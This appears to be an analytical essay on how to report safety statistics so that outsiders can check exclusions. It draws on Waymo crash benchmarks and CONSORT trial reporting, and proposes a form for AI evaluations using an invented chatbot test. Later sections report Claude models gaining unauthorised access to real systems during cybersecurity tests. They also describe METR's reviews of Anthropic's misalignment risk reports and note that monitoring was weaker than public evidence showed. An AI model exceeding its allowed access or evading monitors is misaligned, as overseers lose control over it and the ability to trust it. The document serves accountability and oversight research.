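Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for driverless cars. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order doesn't require them to publish their mileage, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, does so voluntarily.

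Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, so the reduction could range from about 79% to 85% through chance alone.

The human benchmark is less certain than this range suggests. Waymo starts with police records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. These changes to the comparison affect the result as follows:

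| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, as published | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes, without the correction for unreported ones | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% fewer |
| Injury crashes, using Phoenix's human rate for every city | 0.67 | 1.95 | 66% fewer |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

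Using Phoenix's human crash rate everywhere would understate Waymo's advantage, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Waymo's advantage remains large even when Phoenix's rate is used everywhere. The airbag result is especially useful because it doesn't use the correction for unreported crashes.

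Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with a human crash count could make Waymo look much worse. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the comparable human figure is the number of crashed vehicles. Compared with the number of crashes, a driverless fleet with exactly the human rate would appear to crash about 1.8 times as often as human drivers.

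Minor crashes pose a similar problem. Waymo's sensors detect slight contacts that a human driver might never report. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore bases its main comparison on injuries and airbags, and puts minor collisions in a separate download. This is reasonable, since Waymo's more complete reporting would otherwise count against it.

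Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or touched nothing, because police data don't count such vehicles. The exclusion keeps the comparison consistent, but it could omit a crash in which another driver swerved to avoid a Waymo. Researchers can look for these cases by comparing Waymo's list of included crashes with NHTSA's public reports.

### Criticism of the comparison

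Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. The human-driver benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on today's roads, and that nobody has reliable local mileage for sober drivers.

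A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study in collaboration with Waymo, so it was not fully independent.

Waymo's cars often travel empty, so its lower injury rate may partly reflect having fewer people to injure. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as for injuries. This is strong evidence that empty seats aren't the main explanation, though they may still contribute. Waymo also acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, even though crashes are more common late at night.

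There is less evidence on the worst crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. If it can't get the police report for a possible serious injury in time, it marks the case "unknown". If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, Waymo's count would double, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

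Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, its 271 million miles would include about three deaths. A fleet with that death rate would have one death or none over the same distance about 16% of the time.

A crash rate also misses harm that doesn't involve a collision. Atherton and McGregor use a robotaxi blocking an ambulance as an example of an incident. The delay could harm a patient.

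### The 2025 change to crash reporting

In June 2025, NHTSA narrowed its reporting order, so the number of reported crashes would fall even if cars were no safer. Companies no longer had to report driverless crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage and no more serious outcome. For driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise, a vehicle needing a tow was no longer enough on its own to make a crash reportable.

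Waymo's low-speed crashes give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. If the 41% of crashes with almost no change in speed all fell below the damage threshold, a fleet that reported 1,000 crashes under the old rule would report 590 under the new one. The real drop would probably be smaller, because repairing a modern car's bumper can easily cost more than $1,000.

The change hardly affects Waymo's main comparison, since companies must still report crashes with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. It would affect a plot of all reported crashes over time. Release notes from Waymo (2025) list separate government files for the old and new versions of the order, so analysts can see where the series breaks. The new form also dropped the postcode of each crash, which left outside researchers with less information for matching crashes to local crash rates for human drivers until NHTSA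 restored it in September 2025.

### Reporting side effects in trials

Drug researchers also have to count harms they may not have expected. Under CONSORT Harms 2022, an extension of the trial-reporting guideline, they should explain how they looked for side effects. The method can greatly affect the count. In 2006, Bent and colleagues used different questions with 214 men, all taking a placebo. When given a checklist of symptoms, 77% of the men reported a problem, compared with about 14% when asked an open question.

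An AI developer could find many more incidents by scanning conversations than by waiting for complaints. It should therefore state which products it monitored, what share of use it covered and whether it also searched news reports and lawsuits. If it changes its search method, it should publish counts from both the old and new methods for the same period.

Trial researchers also need to report the time at risk. If two groups are the same size, and 20 patients have a side effect during two years on a new drug while 10 have it during one year on an old drug, the yearly rates are the same. The equivalent might be user-weeks or conversations for a chatbot, and completed tasks or hours of work for an agent.

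Researchers running drug trials should report all harmful events, as well as the subset they think the drug caused. If 30 of 1,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack, compared with 10 of 1,000 on a placebo, the drug probably caused about 20 of the heart attacks, even if doctors blamed it for only five. An AI developer that publishes only the incidents it accepts responsibility for could similarly undercount the harm its system caused.

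Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. About half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and another driver may have caused many of them. Excluding crashes caused by other drivers would lower Waymo's rate, but it would bias the comparison with the human benchmark, which includes crashes in which the counted driver was not at fault.

Chatbot developers rarely have such a clear comparison group, and they may never learn what happened to a user after a conversation ended. They can still publish how many deaths and serious injuries they found that followed a relevant conversation, and in how many of those cases reviewers judged that the model had contributed. The first number will include some coincidences, but without it, outsiders can't tell how many cases the reviewers dismissed.

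## Writing the report so that outsiders can check what was left out

Readers who want to check a safety figure often have to collect the numbers behind it from footnotes, change logs and archived web pages, and some are usually missing. A short standard form would put them all in one place. A good model is the flow diagram that medical researchers use to account for every patient in a trial, from first contact to final analysis.

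### The CONSORT 2025 flow diagram

CONSORT 2025, the current version of the trial-reporting guideline, consists of a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram is a column of boxes that splits into one branch per treatment. At the top, researchers enter how many people they considered for the trial, how many they excluded and why. In the next box, they enter how many they randomly assigned to a treatment. In each branch, they record how many people received the treatment, how many dropped out and how many they counted in the main analysis, with reasons for the losses.

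Gaps are easy to spot in a flow diagram because the numbers have to add up. If researchers assigned 300 patients to a drug, lost 20 to follow-up and analysed 265, a reader can see that 15 are unaccounted for. In the Anturane heart trial, a flow diagram would have shown that the team removed eight patients from the drug group and one from the placebo group. It might not have shown that all nine had died, because researchers have to give the reason for an exclusion but not the patient's outcome.

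AI testers often know the outcome of an excluded case, since they may drop a prompt after the model has answered it. A form for AI tests should include that outcome whenever the tester has it. If the test compares two models, the form needs a separate branch for each, because refusals and crashes may remove more cases from one than from the other.

### A form for one test

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot on harmful requests in six languages and announces that it failed on only 0.67% of them. The full form might look like this:

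| Entry | Invented test |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of harmful requests that lead the chatbot, with its normal safeguards on, to break the written policy, with six languages weighted equally |
| Sampling frame | A bank of 2,000 requests, from which a program drew 200 at random for translation |
| Planned cases | 1,200 prompts, 200 in each language, with one answer per prompt |
| Exclusions | 200 because the developer dropped the sixth language, 60 as ambiguous and 40 because of software errors; none graded |
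| Graded cases | 900 |
| Failures before review | 18 (2.0%) |
| Failures after review | 6 severe (0.67%); reviewers reclassified the other 12 as not severe |
| Results by stratum | A separate row for each language |
| Exclusion bounds | 1.5% to 26.5%, counting all 18 failures |
| Changes from the plan | Dropped a language; changed the headline from all violations to severe ones after grading |

The headline figure, 6 divided by 900, is calculated correctly but leaves out 12 mild violations of the policy. The developer had planned to count every violation, and including these 12 triples the rate to 2.0%.

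The 300 missing prompts could raise it further. If the chatbot would have failed on 10% of the prompts in the dropped language and 2% of the other excluded prompts, the full rate would be:

(18 + 0.10 × 200 + 0.02 × 100) / 1,200 = 40 / 1,200 = 3.3%

This is five times the headline figure, partly because it counts mild violations. A reader who cares only about severe ones would need a separate estimate. If a third of all 40 failures were severe, as in the graded cases, the severe rate over the full test would be about 1.1%.

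The 10% and 2% are assumptions, but the exclusion bounds don't depend on them. The bounds are 1.5% (18 failures in 1,200 prompts) and 26.5% (318 failures). The dropped language accounts for two-thirds of the missing prompts, so if the developer tested that language and found 20 failures, the bounds would narrow to 3.2% and 11.5%.

The results by language might be:

| Language | Planned | Ambiguous | Errors | Graded | Flagged | Severe after review |
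|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 5 | 5 | 190 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 200 | 8 | 7 | 185 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 200 | 10 | 8 | 182 | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 200 | 12 | 10 | 178 | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 200 | 25 | 10 | 165 | 7 | 2 |
| Sixth | 200 | – | – | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The fifth language has the highest flagged rate, 4.2%, and also had the most prompts excluded. Its rate would be 3.5% if none of the excluded prompts were flagged and 21% if all of them were. The translation may be poor, since 25 of the 60 ambiguous prompts are in this language. The developer should correct it and run those prompts again.

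A launch post has less space than a system card, but it can still give the main counts in one sentence: "Of 1,200 planned prompts in six languages, we graded 900 in five languages and found six severe failures and 12 milder ones."

### What AI reporting standards require

Several AI standards already cover parts of this form. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for tests of whether a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose formats for AI tests in general. The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the EU has a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Their treatment of excluded cases is:

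| Standard | Exclusion counts | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | No entry in its summary checklist | Number of test items and runs |
| EvalCards | No field in its example cards | List of languages tested |
| Evaluation Cards | Not required | Separate entries for the parts of a test |
| NIST framework | Not required | Record of risks that an organisation does not or cannot measure |
| EU code of practice | Not specifically required | Random samples of test inputs and outputs for the regulator |

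STREAM is the closest to CONSORT, which it cites as a precedent. Testers following its checklist report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the grading method and a measure of uncertainty. They also state what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. However, the developer of the invented chatbot could satisfy the line on the number of items by reporting "900 items". It could also report a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1% for the flagged rate. The likely full rate of 3.3% would lie outside that interval, and readers would have no reason to suspect it.

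An EvalCard fits on about a page. Dhar and colleagues filled one in for a version of OLMo 2, an open model, and the card's safety section has a single score of 80.6, with the metric marked "N.A." Their card for a small Qwen3 model lists 63 languages but has no safety results, and the capability scores aren't split by language. For the invented chatbot, the card would help readers by listing the five tested languages, but they wouldn't learn from it that the developer had planned to test a sixth.

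Evaluation Cards are better structured for reporting results by language, because each score belongs to a particular part of a test. But Reuel and colleagues designed the format to let testers leave fields blank. They also rely on registration systems to record commitments made before a test, so a reader may need a second document to find out what changed.

NIST's framework applies to how a whole organisation manages risk. A developer could record that it did not measure risks in the sixth language and still not report how many prompts it dropped.

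The EU code gives outsiders, mainly the regulator, more to check. Developers who sign it send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more. If developers draw the samples only from graded cases, even a large sample won't include the excluded ones. Five samples are also too few to check a low failure rate. In the invented test, five answers drawn at random from the 900 graded would have about a 10% chance of including any of the 18 failures.

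### How complete published AI results are

Reuel and colleagues checked more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompting setting. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete.

These percentages don't measure exclusions, and they depend on the databases that Reuel and colleagues used, which could lack details that appear in a developer's PDF. The comparison between developers and outsiders is still informative. Where both had reported results, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers had filled in 0.0%.

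Readers can rarely compare one tester's result with another's. In one study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different software or settings could explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this without the missing details.

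The audit itself reports two different totals, 101,843 results in its abstract and 101,955 in its introduction. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions, but a flow diagram would show readers which 112 results account for it.

### How well reporting rules have worked in medicine

In 2012, Turner and colleagues published a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research, on whether CONSORT leads to more complete trial reports. They found 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant.

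The largest difference was in reporting how researchers hid the next treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients. Trial reports described this adequately 45% of the time in endorsing journals and 22% elsewhere. Endorsement might not have caused the difference, because better-run journals may be more likely to endorse a guideline, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such factors.

Researchers also leave numbers out of the flow diagram. Hopewell and colleagues examined 469 trial reports from 2009 and found a diagram in 62% of those in endorsing journals and 29% of the others. Of 236 diagrams they examined from trials with parallel groups, 98% gave the number of patients randomly assigned, but only 54% gave the number in the main analysis. Without that second number, a reader can't calculate how many patients the researchers left out of the analysis.

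Reporting guidance seems to work better when journal editors enforce it. Hopewell and colleagues compared abstracts of trial reports in five leading medical journals before and after CONSORT's developers issued guidance for such abstracts in 2008. Abstracts became more complete in the two journals whose editors actively enforced the guidance, but did not clearly improve in the other three.

A legal duty doesn't guarantee compliance either. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results in a public register within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials that were due to report, and had met the deadline for 41%. Late sponsors risked fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the regulator had not yet fined any of them.

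Europe had a similar problem. In 2018, Goldacre and colleagues found results for about half of the 7,274 trials that should have reported under EU rules. The rate was 68% for trials with commercial sponsors and 11% for the rest, many of them run by universities and hospitals. Companies may have done better because they had staff to deal with regulators. If so, large AI developers should be able to comply with a reporting rule more easily than small ones.

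There is some evidence that stricter rules change results. Kaplan and Irvin looked at 55 large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Before 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcomes in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Registration could explain much of the fall by making it harder to switch outcomes, but standard heart care also improved over the period, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

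### Letting the auditor choose the cases

With a complete form, outsiders know how many cases are missing, but they still have to trust the developer's counts and reasons. To check them, an auditor needs access to the test logs and should choose which cases to examine.

Suppose six of the 60 prompts labeled ambiguous in the invented test had clear wording and drew harmful answers. If the auditor picked 20 of the 60 at random, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the six. A developer that picked the 20 itself could avoid all six, perhaps without meaning to, by choosing the prompts that best illustrated the ambiguity.

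The auditor should also read all 12 reclassified answers and a random sample of the 882 unflagged ones. Before the auditor draws the sample, the developer should hand over a complete list of runs, each with an ID number. The auditor can then check the number of runs listed against the servers' count of requests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example of what an incomplete list can hide. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access.

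In August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set of transcripts that their search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. They found the set because they were assembling transcripts to give to an outsider, METR, which had not yet examined it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate how often the search misses one. A search that caught only half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four of these.

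An auditor could sample the roughly 472 million transcripts that the initial scan did not select. But even if 3,000 random transcripts contained no incidents, up to about 472,000 of the unselected transcripts could still contain one. To check for a handful of serious events, the auditor has to test the search method, for example by adding realistic fake incidents and counting how many it finds.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

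Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR has reviewed several of them with access to material the public can't see. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's report that covered whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was low. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences between them.

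The next report was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes a section on the scope of its redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the risk that a model would act against its developer's or users' wishes when the stakes were high. They worked only from the internal version of the report and had no access to the underlying logs.

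Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

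Readers of the public report therefore saw a more favourable selection of evidence about the monitoring than METR did. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Anthropic could still have reported the number of known failures, their severity and the number of cases it had checked.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during the company's checks. Without this disclosure, a reader could not tell an uncensored review from one that had lost its worst findings. A veto is still a problem, since the public might never hear of a review that the developer blocked.

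Anthropic later agreed to different terms. In October, it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used it extensively in the first major assessment under closer access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. Readers can learn from this list, as from the exclusions entry in the form, that evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is.

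The private material also affected METR's view of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which partly supports the public wording.

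METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Both 1.97 and 1.2 are below 2, but a reader who cares about the threshold would react very differently to them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning.

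### Dangerous details and trade secrets

Developers have a strong reason to withhold some test material. A prompt that gets weapon instructions from a model would be dangerous to publish, and the answer might be too. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that weaknesses described in a public report could also end up in search indexes and in the training data of future models. Anthropic described some of them only in the unredacted version for that reason.

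Developers can usually publish counts without such details. The developer of the invented chatbot could say that it excluded 60 prompts as ambiguous without printing any of them. Very detailed counts are riskier. A table of failure rates for 30 named poisons would show an attacker which ones to ask about. The developer could publish one total for all 30 and give the full table to an independent body.

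STREAM has a similar arrangement, in which developers leave sensitive details out of the public report but show them to a third party, such as a government AI security institute, which adds a statement to the report. For a safety figure, the third party should confirm how many cases were excluded, why they were excluded and any failures among them, because readers can't calculate anything from a statement that it has only seen the material.

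Trade secret claims are harder for outsiders to assess because the developer knows best what would help its rivals. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is plausible for research methods but is a poor reason to withhold the number of prompts that crashed.

When a count is commercially sensitive, a percentage may be enough, because readers can calculate the exclusion bounds from rates alone. For example, OpenAI could publish the percentage of ChatGPT traffic that its forecasts leave out and keep the total private. Readers would still need the number of cases in the test to calculate the sampling error.

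Publishing counts is less useful when the evidence isn't a rate. According to METR, much of the redacted material on AI research had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Publishing the number of documents on each side would not resolve that. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement in such cases, so it matters more who pays the evaluator, what access it has and whether the developer can block its findings.

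### Cost and box-ticking

Filling in the form should take little work if the testing software records a status for each run, such as "graded", "error" or "removed by reviewer", because a program can then add up the totals. Reuel and colleagues warn that people have rarely adopted documentation they must complete by hand, partly because it repeats work they have already done for a system card. A program should therefore fill in the form from the logs, with people adding only the estimand, the reasons for exclusions and the changes from the plan.

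An outside check takes more time. In the invented test, an auditor might read the 60 ambiguous prompts, the 12 reclassified answers and 100 unflagged ones. At five minutes each, this would take about 14 hours, though specialist subjects would take longer. Testing the missing language may be expensive if the developer can't find reviewers who speak it. The developer could start with 50 of the 200 prompts. If the chatbot failed on five, the 95% confidence interval for that language would be about 3% to 22%, which is wide but much narrower than the 0% to 100% range without any testing.

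A developer could also complete every entry and still mislead readers. It might list all 300 exclusions as "other", or avoid reporting most of them by planning a smaller test. If it had planned to test only five languages, the form would show 1,000 prompts, 100 exclusions and bounds of 1.8% and 11.8%. That range would look much better than the one for six languages, but the developer would know no more about the sixth language.

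CONSORT partly addresses this problem by starting the diagram with everyone the researchers considered including. For an AI test, the form should likewise start with the languages, products and kinds of request that the developer supports. A developer may have a good reason to test only some of them, but the estimand and the headline should then refer only to the ones tested.

Software can reject a form if the exclusions and graded cases don't add up to the planned total, but a person has to judge whether the reasons for the exclusions are honest. In the invented test, the auditor should probably begin with the 25 ambiguous prompts in the fifth language, because the chatbot also had its highest failure rate in that language.
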